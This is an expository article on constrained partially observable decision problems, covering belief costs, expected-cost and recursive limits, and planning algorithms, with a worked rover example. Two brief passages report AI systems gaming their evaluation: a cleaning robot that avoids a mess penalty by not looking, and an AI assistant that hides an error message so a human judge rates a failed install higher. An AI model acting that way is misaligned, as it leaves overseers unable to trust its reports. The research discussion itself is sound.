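# Safety Costs That Depend on Hidden State in Constrained Partially Observable Decision Problems

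## Hidden state, beliefs and the three places a cost can be read

A constrained partially observable Markov decision process, or constrained POMDP, models an agent that tries to maximize reward while keeping a measure of harm under a limit, but cannot directly see the facts on which the reward and harm depend. Engineers often face such problems. In *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008) give the example of maintaining bridges and airframes. Fatigue damage builds up out of sight, inspection detects it imperfectly, and the maintainer wants the cheapest schedule of inspections, repairs and replacements that keeps the chance of failure at about one in a million. Another of their examples is a radio device that uses a frequency band while the band's main user is silent. The device has only partial measurements of the spectrum, and the limit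 applies to the probability of colliding with the main user's signal.

In both cases the harm depends on something nobody can see when the agent decides, so a rule such as "keep the damage below 5" is incomplete. It could limit the average damage over all possible outcomes, the expected damage given what the agent has since learned, or the probability that the damage exceeds 5. These readings can lead to different actions.

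### Acting without seeing the state

In a Markov decision process, the model that partially observable problems extend, the world is in some state s at each step. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s,a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s,a,s′). "Markov" means that the current state contains everything that bears on the future. Because the agent always knows this state, its policy, or rule for choosing actions, can be a map from states to actions.

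In a POMDP, the agent does not observe the state directly. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the agent receives an observation o after each action, and an observation function Z(s′,a,o) gives the probability of that observation when action a has led to state s′. The agent knows only its history, the sequence of actions and observations so far, so a policy maps histories to actions or to probabilities of actions. Memory is important because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a robot in an office building would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same if it reacted only to its latest observation.

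Histories grow without end, but there is a way to compress them. A belief b is a probability distribution over states given the history, with b(s) the probability of state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = Z(s′,a,o) · Σₛ T(s,a,s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b,a)

The sum gives the probability of each next state, given the old belief and the action. The factor Z then weights each state by how likely it makes the observation, and dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

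Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example. Four squares lie in a row from west to east. The third is the goal and looks different; the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays put. The robot starts on one of the three ordinary squares, each equally likely. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is on the easternmost square, even though it has seen only ordinary squares.

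The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail of the past would improve its knowledge of the present state. A planner can therefore treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observable decision process. However, there are infinitely many beliefs even when the original problem has only two states.

The model also treats a sensor reading as an action, one that mainly changes the belief. Other actions can provide information too. A robot that stops to ask the way gains information but takes time to do so, and one that drives forward can learn about its surroundings by crashing into a dead end.

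### Adding a cost and a limit

Researchers added limits to the visible-state model first. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the constrained Markov decision process, for which they cite Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph. It has a cost function C(s,a) alongside the reward, and a threshold ĉ. In its most popular form the problem is to

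maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ ĉ,

where E is the average over everything random and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight.

A limit on cost expresses a different kind of preference from a reward with a weighted cost subtracted, although algorithms do use such weights, called Lagrange multipliers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows this difference in its study of which goals a single reward signal can capture. Suppose one gamble meets the limit and another earns more reward but breaks it. Under the constraint, the first is better. Now replace each gamble with a coin flip between it and the same very safe outcome. Both mixtures may now meet the limit, in which case the one containing the riskier gamble is better because it earns more reward. An agent that maximises the expected value of a single quantity never reverses its ranking in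 this way.

A constrained POMDP combines the two extensions. Isom and colleagues gave an early definition, with observations, a cost function and a limit on expected total cost. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same core definition and allows policies to depend on the whole history. Isom and colleagues require the limit to hold for every possible initial state, while Zaccaria and colleagues average over the initial states. This difference may matter a lot to someone who does not know the initial state.

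An agent that can see the state can look up each cost as it arises and keep a running total, but when the state is hidden the agent can usually only estimate what it has incurred. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes in a remark that the decision-maker knows the cost of every state and action but, because it does not know the state, does not know which cost it has just incurred. The exception is a cost that does not depend on the hidden part of the state, such as fuel read off a reliable gauge. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that the accumulated cost is then always observable and the mathematics becomes much simpler.

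### The rover in the cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a rover that must reach the end of one of two tunnels. A simplified version can be worked by hand.

Tunnel A gives a reward of 12 and is rocky with probability 0.5. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. Tunnel B gives a reward of 10 and is never rocky. Before choosing, the rover may take one free reading of tunnel A with a sensor that is right with probability 0.8, whether the tunnel is rocky or smooth. The limit on cost is 5, and there is no discounting. The probabilities, the damage and the limit come from Ho and colleagues' cave example. The rewards match a variant they work through, in which always picking tunnel A earns 12 on average and starting with tunnel B earns 10, but both policies in that variant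 have an expected cost of 5. The version here simplifies theirs by treating the two figures as fixed rewards for the tunnels, and it adds the option to leave the sensor off.

The hidden state is whether tunnel A is rocky, and a reading does not change it, so updating the belief requires only the sensor's accuracy. The sensor reads "rocky" correctly with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and incorrectly with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, for a total of 0.5. Given this reading, the probability of rocks is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The sensor reads "smooth" the other half of the time, and the probability of rocks is then 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

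### Reading the cost from the state, the belief or the observation

The true-state cost, C(s,a), is the cost that the actual state and action determine, whether or not anyone finds out what it is. For a drive through tunnel A, it is either 10 or 0.

The belief cost averages the true-state cost over a belief:

C(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) C(s,a)

Tunnel A has a belief cost of 5 before any reading, 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "smooth". Planners use the belief cost because they can compute it, and using it in place of the hidden state's cost does not change the average. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* derives this from a basic property of conditional expectation, that averaging first over the states compatible with each history and then over the histories gives the same result as averaging over all states and histories at once. In the cave, the two readings are equally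 likely, so the average belief cost after a reading is half of 8 plus half of 2, which is 5, the same as before the reading.

Kaelbling and colleagues concede that the corresponding formula for reward seems to reward the agent for "merely believing" that things are going well. They answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model of the world, so the belief contains the true probabilities. This defence does not apply when the model is wrong.

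The belief cost can also be averaged over only the worst part of the belief. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, argue that the ordinary mean can mask dangerous states, and replace it with this tail average, called conditional value at risk. After a "smooth" reading, the same belief and table of costs give tunnel A a belief cost of 2 when averaged over the whole belief, 4 over the worst half and 10 over the worst fifth.

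An observation cost depends only on what someone or something observes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the best-known example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and can do well by closing its eyes. For the rover, a simple observation cost would be 10 for entering tunnel A after the sensor has read "rocky" and 0 otherwise. The three costs of driving through tunnel A compare as follows:

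| Sensor reading | True-state cost | Belief cost | Observation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None taken | 10 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 |
| "Rocky" | 10 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 8 | 10 |
| "Smooth" | 10 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the rover always takes the reading and then enters tunnel A whatever the result, all three costs average 5, and a designer who tested the rover only this way would find nothing wrong with the observation cost. If the rover enters tunnel A with the sensor off, the observation cost drops to 0, but the wheels take as much damage as before.

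This fault lies in the particular charge, and a better charge exists in principle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that some function of actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, because the designer can compute the belief from them and then the objective from the belief. For the rover, this function would charge 5 for entering tunnel A without a reading, 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "smooth", which is the belief cost written as a function of the history. That is easy with one sensor and one reading. In realistic tasks, according to the paper, such a function often involves long-term dependencies so complicated that it is prohibitively hard to use, and designers settle for a partial measure.

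### Hidden from whom

It matters who a state is hidden from. In the planning literature, it is usually hidden from the agent. The rover, for example, does not know about the rocks, but the problem's designer has given it a correct table of costs and probabilities.

The designer, who chooses the cost and the limit, may observe more or less than the agent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the designer a separate stream of observations, which may include things the agent never observes. An engineer who builds the cave in a simulator knows where the rocks are and can train the rover on the true-state cost, even if the rover will later have only its sensor in real caves. An engineer who trains the rover in a real cave may have only the sensor log, and must then use an observation cost or a cost based on their own belief about the state.

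Sometimes the cost comes from a person who watches the agent and judges how well it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting in which the agent sees the full state but the human judge does not. In one example, an AI assistant tries to install software and fails in two separate runs. The error message appears on the screen in the first run, but the assistant hides it in the second. A judge who takes the absence of an error message as a good sign prefers the second run. The paper represents the judge by a belief over what happened given what was visible, and this belief may differ from the agent's. The term "belief cost" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whose belief it uses. The rover can compute a cost from its own belief, and a controller on the surface can assign one after looking at a photograph. Both costs are averages over hidden states,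 but they can differ greatly.

### Four kinds of limit

Once the cost and its source are settled, the limit can still apply in different ways. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) divides earlier work on constrained POMDPs into limits that hold in expectation and limits on the probability of a violation. Ho and colleagues add a stricter version of the expectation limit. For visible states, the survey by Wachi and colleagues includes the extreme version of the probability limit, in which the constraint must hold with probability one. For the rover, a violation means a total true-state cost above 5, which is the same as driving over rocks because rocks cost 10.

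An expected-cost constraint limits the expected total cost, computed once from the initial belief. A recursive constraint also applies a limit at every history the policy can reach, counting the expected cost both so far and still to come. A chance constraint limits the probability that a violation occurs. An almost-sure constraint requires that probability to be zero.

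## The view that the average cost from the start should be limited

Most planning methods for constrained POMDPs use the expected-cost constraint. As with visible states, the goal is to maximise the expected discounted reward while keeping the expected discounted cost from the initial belief at or below ĉ. This expected cost is an average over the initial hidden state, how the state will change, what the agent will observe, and any random choices the policy makes. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit.

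### Budgets and failure rates

A limit on average cost suits someone who pays for many things out of one budget. In *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, Walraven and Spaan (2018) give the example of a road authority that has a fixed sum for maintaining several bridges, whose condition it can only partly observe. If one bridge needs more than expected and another needs less, the authority can move money between them.

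An average cost can also represent a failure rate. In *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2011) described a spoken dialogue system that loses one point of reward for every turn and incurs a cost of 1 when a dialogue fails. Limiting the average cost therefore limits the share of dialogues that fail, a figure that dialogue engineers already use. In *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues (2015) note that the same method works for other bad events. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to the event, ends the run when it occurs and does not discount, the expected cost equals the probability of the event.

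Discounting can be unsuitable for both uses, because money spent next month still comes out of the budget in full. Walraven and Spaan therefore plan over a fixed number of steps without discounting.

With a limit, the designer states how much cost is acceptable, and the planner works out how heavily to weight cost against reward. The designer could instead choose the weight and subtract the weighted cost from the reward. Walraven and Spaan argue that often nobody knows in advance which weight will keep the cost under the limit, and that trying all of them is practical only for small problems.

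### The rover with a limit of 4

Suppose that the limit on the rover's expected damage is 4 instead of 5. Always entering tunnel A causes expected damage of 5, so it now breaks the limit. With the sensor off, the rover can enter tunnel A with probability p, which causes expected damage of 5p. The largest p within the limit is 0.8, and the expected reward is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6.

When the sensor is on, the rover enters tunnel A with probability p after "smooth" and q after "rocky". Each reading comes up half the time, so the expected cost is ½ × 2p + ½ × 8q = p + 4q. The expected reward is 10 + p + q. Entering tunnel A adds the same reward after either reading but does four times as much expected damage after "rocky", so the rover should always enter after "smooth" (p = 1). That uses 1 of the 4 units, and the other 3 allow q = 0.75. The expected reward is then 11.75.

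Both totals are linear in how often each history and action occur together. Under the best policy, the rover enters tunnel A after "smooth" in 0.5 of all runs, enters it after "rocky" in 0.375, and takes tunnel B after "rocky" in 0.125. Multiplying these frequencies by the belief costs 2, 8 and 0 gives 4, and multiplying them by the rewards gives 11.75. Finding the best frequencies is therefore a linear program, which means maximising one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. Dividing 0.375 by 0.5, the total frequency of "rocky", gives the policy's probability of entering tunnel A after "rocky", which is 0.75. Longer problems also need equations to make the agent act at each belief as often as it arrives there.

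A fixed penalty on damage can almost replace the limit. In this example, the penalty is 0.25 of reward for each unit of expected damage. After "smooth", tunnel A is then worth 12 − 0.25 × 2 = 11.5, more than the 10 from tunnel B. After "rocky", it is worth 12 − 0.25 × 8 = 10, the same as tunnel B. The penalty also gives the value of loosening the limit slightly, since raising it from 4 to 4.1 would raise the best reward by 0.025. However, the penalty does not settle the tie after "rocky". It makes always entering tunnel A (expected damage 5) as good as entering it only after "smooth" (expected damage 1), so the limit is still needed to set the probability of entering tunnel A after "rocky" at 0.75.

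This price is the Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ. In the rover's case, the best value after charges is 10.75, and the allowance of 4 is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1. Their sum equals the constrained optimum, 11.75, so pricing loses no value. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this equality holds in general when the state is visible, provided that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) extends the result to teams of agents that each see only part of the state.

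### Why the best policy may flip a coin

If the rover could not randomise, its best reward would be 11 with the sensor and 10 without it. Kim and colleagues show that the same can happen in a problem with infinitely many possible beliefs. An agent starts in a known state where one action, "act", gives a reward of 1, incurs a cost of 1 and ends the task. At each step the agent waits, there is a 10% chance that the opportunity disappears without the agent knowing, after which acting still incurs a cost of 1 but gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 0.95.

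An agent that doesn't randomise cannot act at once, because that would cost 1. It has to wait one step, after which discounting reduces the cost to 0.9, and its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that acts at once with probability 0.95, and otherwise never acts, has an expected reward of 0.95 and an expected cost of exactly 0.95.

Kim and colleagues' planner needs little randomness. With one cost limit, it needs to mix at most two plans at any belief, and each additional limit adds at most one more plan.

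### Two values for every plan

Isom and colleagues had earlier published an exact dynamic programming method for constrained POMDPs that extends a standard way of representing plans. A plan consists of an action to take now and a further plan for each possible observation. Its vector lists its expected reward in each hidden state. The average of these rewards, weighted by the probabilities in a belief, is the plan's expected reward at that belief. In the constrained version, every plan has two vectors, one for reward and one for cost. For entering tunnel A, the reward vector is (12, 12) and the cost vector is (10, 0), with the rocky state listed first and the smooth state second.

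The planner builds longer plans from shorter ones by combining every action with every choice of follow-up plan for each observation. The number of plans grows very quickly, so after each round the planner prunes those that are not the best at any belief. Without a cost limit, it can use a linear program to check whether a given plan is better than all the others at some belief. A cost limit complicates this check because another plan counts only at beliefs where its own cost is acceptable. This condition requires a yes-or-no variable for each of the other plans, so the linear program becomes a mixed-integer program, which is generally much harder to solve.

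Isom and colleagues tried the method on a problem in which an agent must raise an alarm soon after a hidden change, with a limit of 0.20 on the probability of a false alarm. A conservative rule waits until the probability of a change exceeds 0.80. After four rounds of planning, which look only four steps ahead, their method gave a rule that raises the alarm at 0.40. This rule would break the limit if it ran until it raised an alarm. In their example, a single observation can lift a probability of 0.40 to at most about 0.73, so at least a quarter of the alarms would be false.

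Kim and colleagues found that the method has two further faults: it considers only deterministic policies, and it discards plans that exceed the limit at any intermediate stage of planning, although the problem limits only the total cost from the start. They corrected the pruning test to check whether, at every belief, some mixture of other plans earns at least as much reward for no more cost. This test is even harder because it multiplies two unknowns, the belief and the weights of the mixture. On the alarm problem, the original method got no further than six rounds and the corrected one no further than five.

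### Planning from a selection of beliefs

Kim and colleagues therefore also gave an approximate method, which plans only at a sample of beliefs. Each belief in the sample comes with an allowance, the expected cost that the agent may still incur from there. If the agent has an allowance d and takes action a at belief b, its next allowance is

d′ = (d − C(b,a)) / γ.

The subtraction uses the belief cost. For each pair of belief and allowance, a small linear program finds the highest-reward mixture of plans whose expected cost is within the allowance. While planning, the method divides the allowance among the possible observations in proportion to their probabilities. This shortcut means that allowance left over after one observation cannot be used for a high-cost action after another.

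The method easily ran past ten rounds on the alarm problem. It also handled a flight-booking dialogue with 1,945 hidden states, where a tighter limit on wrong tickets made the system ask more questions. Kim and colleagues warn that the policy can exceed the limit because the method estimates costs from the sampled beliefs.

Poupart and colleagues instead use the linear program over frequencies. It has a variable for each pair of belief and action, and infinitely many beliefs are often reachable, so they choose a finite set of beliefs that includes certainty about each state. When an observation leads to a belief outside the set, they replace it with a weighted average of beliefs inside the set. Solving the program gives a policy that a small controller can store and run.

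The replacement introduces errors, some of them predictable. The program's reward estimate is never below the true optimum, so the gap between that estimate and the controller's actual reward bounds how much better any other policy could be. The cost estimate can be too high or too low, so Poupart and colleagues compute the controller's exact cost. If it is above the limit, they repeat the planning with a stricter artificial limit until the true cost meets the original one.

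They compared approximate linear programming with Kim and colleagues' method on nine problems, allowing about 1,000 seconds for each. Approximate linear programming found a policy within the limit on all nine, while the older method found none on five of them. On the booking dialogue, it needed an average of 2.51 discounted turns, compared with 2.81 for the older method. On another problem it earned 2.87, but by its own bounds the optimum could have been as high as 9.93. *LP-based solution methods for constrained POMDPs* (2022) continued this work, using a regular grid of beliefs and linear programs for both finite and infinite horizons.

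### Building a mixture one policy at a time

Column generation, which Walraven and Spaan developed from a method published in 2000, uses a linear program whose variables are the probabilities of whole policies. There are far too many policies to list, so the planner begins with the cheapest one and adds others as it needs them. It repeats two steps:

1. Find the best mixture of the policies on the list that keeps the average cost within the limit. The linear program also yields a price λ for cost.
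2. Solve an ordinary POMDP, with no limit, for the reward R − λC, and add the resulting policy to the list.

When the multiplier on the cost limit stops changing, the mixture is optimal. For the rover with its sensor and a limit of 4, the list of policies starts with "always take tunnel B". The limit is not binding yet, so the multiplier is 0.

| Price of damage | Best policy at that price | Its reward | Its cost | Reward of the best mixture afterwards |
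|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always enter A | 12 | 5 | 11.6 |
| 0.40 | Enter A only after "smooth" | 11 | 1 | 11.75 |
| 0.25 | No improvement | – | – | 11.75 |

The final mixture is "always enter A" with probability 0.75 and "enter A only after 'smooth'" with probability 0.25. The rover picks one of these at random before it sets out, then follows it without randomizing again. Over many runs, it behaves exactly as if it had made the random choice after reading "rocky".

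The main advantage is that the second step can use any ordinary POMDP planner. When several agents share one budget, each agent's problem can also be solved separately with the same penalty per unit of cost, and Walraven and Spaan prove that at most one agent has to randomise. In practice they solve these problems approximately. On small mazes, column generation and approximate linear programming both found optimal policies. On a larger maze that allowed at most two moves on average, the reward was 118.66 with column generation and 64.58 with approximate linear programming. On the Hallway problem, the rewards were 166.65 and 68.93 respectively, although the optimum could have been up to 94 higher than column generation's result.

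*Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2025) still uses this idea. It adjusts one multiplier shared by many partly observed processes and plans for each process separately with point-based value iteration.

### Searching while acting

All these methods compute a policy in advance from an explicit model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, plan during the run instead and need only a simulator. Before each action, the planner samples a possible hidden state from its belief and simulates a future from there. It stores the results in a tree of histories, where each history and action has an average future reward Q_R and an average future cost Q_C. The search favours actions with a high value of

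Q_R − λQ_C,

plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. After each simulation the planner adjusts the price:

λ ← λ + α(Q_C − ĉ),

where α is a step size and Q_C is the estimated cost of the action that currently looks best. If that cost is above the limit, the price rises, and if it is below the limit, the price falls. For the rover, the price would hover around 0.25. When two actions are nearly tied, the planner chooses between them at random, with probabilities that bring the expected cost to the limit. Once the agent has acted, the planner updates the remaining allowance and searches again.

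Lee and colleagues compared this with a simpler search that forbids any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. The simpler search mostly acted at random, because early estimates for every action were over the limit. They also tested their planner on simulated rovers that collect rocks of unknown quality, with a cost limit of 1. On a version with 12,544 states, approximate linear programming produced a policy with a cost of 1.20, while the tree search had a cost of 0.56 and earned more reward. On a version with about 7.4 million states, the tree search had a cost of 0.69. The planner did less well on the video game Pong, where the cost rose as the paddle moved away from the centre. The average cost was about 25 with a limit of 20, and the planner lost most of the points.

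The multiplier reaches the right value only after enough simulations, so a search that ends early may choose an action that breaks the limit. To address this, *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) searches over ready-made controllers, such as "find out where you are" or "go to the goal", instead of single movements. If every controller keeps its expected cost within the budget it receives, the whole plan meets the limit no matter how short the search is. The guarantee depends on an engineer being able to write such controllers.

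In a test with a robot that must find its position before heading for a goal, this planner earned 68.6, while two earlier tree searches earned 5.9 and −9.2. All three stayed under the cost limit of 0.1. On a carbon storage problem with a leakage limit of one millionth, the planner had no leaks in ten simulations, but ten are too few to confirm that it meets such a strict limit.

Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) argue in *Threshold UCT* that earlier constrained tree searches either struggle to find safe policies or are too cautious. Their search keeps a curve of possible trade-offs between reward and cost at each point in the tree, so it does not depend on finding the one correct weight for cost relative to reward. They developed it for problems where the state is visible.

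In a grid world for which Zaccaria and colleagues report planned policies, noisy observations reduced the agent's reward more than the cost limit did. With noisy observations and a cost limit of about 0.692, the agent earned a reward of 3.426. Removing the limit raised the reward to 3.898 and the cost to 1.302. Keeping the limit but letting the agent see the state raised the reward to 4.162.

### What a satisfied limit promises

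If the model is correct, the average cost over many independent runs will settle at or below an expected-cost limit. A company that sends a thousand rovers into separate caves under a limit of 4 can expect about 400 of them to damage their wheels, with an average damage close to 4 per rover. The limit is much less informative for a company with one rover. Its damage will be either 0 or 10, with a 0.4 probability of 10 whether or not the rover uses its sensor.

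Spending on bridges varies less, but in most runs it still differs from the average. In one of Walraven and Spaan's tests, two bridges shared a limit of 667 on expected spending. Over a million simulated runs, spending met the limit on average, with a standard deviation of 119. An authority that must not overspend in any year would have to keep a reserve or set a lower limit.

Mixtures of policies make the gap between the average and a single run especially clear. A rover that has drawn "always enter A" has an expected damage of 5, which is over the limit of 4, before it has seen anything. Only the rovers that drew the other policy bring the average down.

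Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that the actual cost of a run may exceed the limit. They consider limiting actual costs instead but advise against it, because a crash or a system failure can rarely be ruled out completely. Often no policy would meet such a limit, or the only ones that did would be so cautious that they perform badly most of the time. This is a good argument against requiring a zero probability of violation, but it does not rule out limits of intermediate strictness.

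The average also combines situations that a designer may want to limit separately. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet an averaged limit by having no violations in easy scenarios and frequent violations in a hard one. For example, with ten equally common scenarios and a 5% limit on violations, a policy could fail half the time in one scenario if it never failed in the other nine. The paper contrasts an averaged limit with a separate limit for each scenario.

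Isom and colleagues require the limit to hold for every initial state, which has a similar effect. The rover's expected damage must then be at most 4 even if tunnel A is rocky. This lowers the probability with which the rover can enter tunnel A after a "rocky" reading from 0.75 to 0.25, and its reward falls from 11.75 to 11.25.

Under the ordinary limit, the rover that reads "rocky" enters tunnel A with probability 0.75, so its expected damage at that moment is 6. The limit allows this because the planner computed the average before the reading, when "smooth" was just as likely.

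## The view that the limit should hold again after every observation

Ho and colleagues argue that a limit on the average cost from the start permits behaviour that few people would expect from a safety rule. In their cave example, the limit is 5. A rover that takes its reading and then enters tunnel A whatever the result meets this limit, because the expected costs of 2 after "smooth" and 8 after "rocky" average to 5. This plan also earns the highest reward. In half of all runs, the rover learns that tunnel A is probably rocky and enters it anyway, even though tunnel B would have zero cost.

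Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and attribute it to the problem's definition of the limit, not to the algorithms that solve it. Banning random choices would not prevent it either, because the policy "always enter tunnel A" is already deterministic.

### Why replanning gives a different answer

Suppose the rover stops after reading "rocky" and plans again with the same limit of 5. The "smooth" reading can no longer happen, so nothing offsets the expected cost of 8. The plan therefore changes to taking tunnel B, even though the model and the limit are the same.

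In an ordinary POMDP, if a plan is optimal from the start, the rest of it is still optimal at every point the agent reaches. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and dynamic programming relies on it to solve the later parts of a problem first. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that a limit on an average can break the principle even when the state is visible.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example, in which the average time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. With probability 0.5, the system enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the agent chooses between an action with a reward of 10 per step and one with a reward of 20 that leads to bad states 10% of the time. Choosing the second action gives an average of 15%, calculated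 from the start, which breaks the limit. An agent that started at the choice could take that action, because 10% is within the limit. Limiting the average from the start makes the agent more cautious here, since it gives up reward because of a region it has already avoided.

Replanning can also reduce the reward. In a variant of the cave that Ho and colleagues tested, the rover first chooses between a route that earns 10 at an expected cost of 5 and an approach to tunnel A, where it gets a reading. Approaching and then always entering tunnel A earns 12. A rover that approached and then replanned averaged 6.12 over 100 runs, because it had already passed up the route that earns 10.

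### How much harm an unlikely history can carry

The rover's 8 is a mild case. Let p be the probability of some history, c the expected total cost given that history, and m the average total cost in all other cases. A limit on the average from the start requires

p·c + (1 − p)·m ≤ ĉ.

If costs are never negative, m is at least 0, so p·c ≤ ĉ and therefore

c ≤ ĉ / p.

If every other history costs nothing, a limit of 5 allows a history with probability 0.5 to have an expected cost of up to 10, and one with probability 0.01 to have an expected cost of up to 500. If the other histories have an expected cost of m, a history with probability p can have an expected cost of at most (ĉ − (1 − p)·m) / p, where ĉ is the limit. For the rover, this is (5 − 0.5 × 2) / 0.5 = 8, which equals its expected cost after "rocky".

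The harm must also be possible. The rover's wheels can suffer at most 10 units of damage, so no reading could lead to an expected cost of 500. The bound matters more when the worst possible cost is far above the limit, as it usually is when the limit is on the probability of a disaster. A limit of 0.001 on the probability of a crash allows a 10% chance of crashing after a history with probability 0.01, and a certain crash after a history with probability 0.001.

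Chong and colleagues make the same point with a lottery. A person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. If the person loses the lottery and lives modestly, the share is 0.2. Because losing is very likely, staying 0.1 below the limit in that case permits much more time broke after a win. If the probability of winning is ε, a winner may be broke for a share of up to 0.2 + 0.1/ε. This exceeds 1 when ε is below one in eight, so the limit no longer restrains a winner. The best plan is then to squander the prize, because winning was so unlikely that what happens afterwards hardly affects the average.

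### The recursive constraint

Ho and colleagues propose to apply the limit again at every history that the policy can reach. They call the resulting model a recursively constrained POMDP. It needs a measure of the cost so far. For a history hₜ of t steps, this is

W(hₜ) = C(b₀,a₀) + γ C(b₁,a₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹ C(bₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁),

where each term is the belief cost of an action when the agent took it. If V(hₜ) is the expected discounted cost from that point on, the policy must satisfy

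W(hₜ) + γᵗ V(hₜ) ≤ ĉ

at every reachable history. Ho and colleagues call such a policy admissible. At the start nothing has been spent, so the condition there is the ordinary expected-cost constraint, and the recursive version adds to it.

After "rocky", the rover has incurred no cost yet, but its expected cost in tunnel A is 8, which exceeds the limit, so it must take tunnel B. After "smooth", its expected cost in tunnel A is 2, so it may enter. Under this rule, a rover that always takes its reading earns 11 instead of 12.

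The same condition can be written as a remaining allowance d. It starts at the limit and shrinks with each action:

d(h₀) = ĉ,  d(hₜ₊₁) = (d(hₜ) − C(bₜ,aₜ)) / γ.

The expected future cost V(hₜ) must never exceed the allowance d(hₜ). The update divides the allowance by γ because discounting restarts at the next step. Kim and colleagues used the same update to guide their planner towards a limit on the average cost measured from the start. In the recursive version, the allowance is itself a limit, and it is the same after every observation that could follow an action, so a low expected cost after one observation cannot offset a high one after another.

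Good luck earlier in the same run can still help. Suppose the rover visits several such caves in a row, with a total limit of 5 and no discounting. If it reads "smooth" in the first cave and enters tunnel A, its allowance falls to 3. If the same happens in the second cave, its allowance falls to 1. In the third cave, tunnel A would cost 2 even after "smooth", so the rover must take tunnel B. A rover that read "rocky" in the first two caves and took tunnel B both times would still have its full allowance.

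W records expected costs, and later evidence does not change it. Suppose the rover observes "smooth" and enters tunnel A, which adds 2 to W, and then detects that its wheels have broken. The true-state cost was 10, but W stays at 2 and the remaining allowance stays at 3. W would not decrease if the rover found the tunnel smooth, either. The recursive constraint therefore does not keep the expected total cost, given everything the agent now knows, below the limit.

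In any problem where the agent eventually discovers its true costs, revising W after each new piece of evidence would turn the limit into a ban on any chance of exceeding it. After a "smooth" reading, there is still a 20% chance that tunnel A is rocky. If the rover entered and noticed the damage, the revised W would jump to 10, above the limit of 5. A policy that risked this at any reachable history would be inadmissible, so the rover could never enter tunnel A. Ho and colleagues want to avoid such a ban because they consider it too conservative when the state is uncertain. Their version allows an overrun that comes from not knowing the state, but not one that the agent already expects when it acts.

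### Deterministic policies and Bellman's principle

Under the ordinary limit, the best policy may need to randomise. Ho and colleagues prove that under the recursive constraint, a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever there is at least one admissible policy.

The proof starts with a policy that chooses at random between several actions at some history. Each action leads to different histories, because a history records the action taken, and the limit must hold at every one of them. An action with a low safety cost therefore cannot compensate for one with a high safety cost. If the rover flips a coin after "rocky" and enters tunnel A as a result, its next history has a W of 8, whatever the odds were. Every action in the mixture must then be admissible when the agent takes it for certain. At least one of them earns as much reward as the mixture does on average, so the policy can take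 that action instead. Doing the same at every history where the policy randomises removes all the randomness without losing reward.

A second theorem shows that Bellman's principle holds again when planning uses the pair (b, d), made up of the belief and the remaining allowance. The allowance is needed because two histories can lead to the same belief with different amounts of the allowance already used. Nothing else from the history is needed, because given the pair, an action and an observation, Bayes' rule gives the next belief and the formula above gives the next allowance.

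The theorem concerns an attempt to improve an optimal policy by one step. At each pair, the planner considers the actions whose expected total cost from there is at most d, and picks the one with the highest reward. This cannot raise the reward, since the original policy was already optimal. It also cannot lead to a pair with no admissible action, because Ho and colleagues assign such pairs an infinite cost. Any action that might lead to one therefore has an infinite expected cost, and the planner rejects it.

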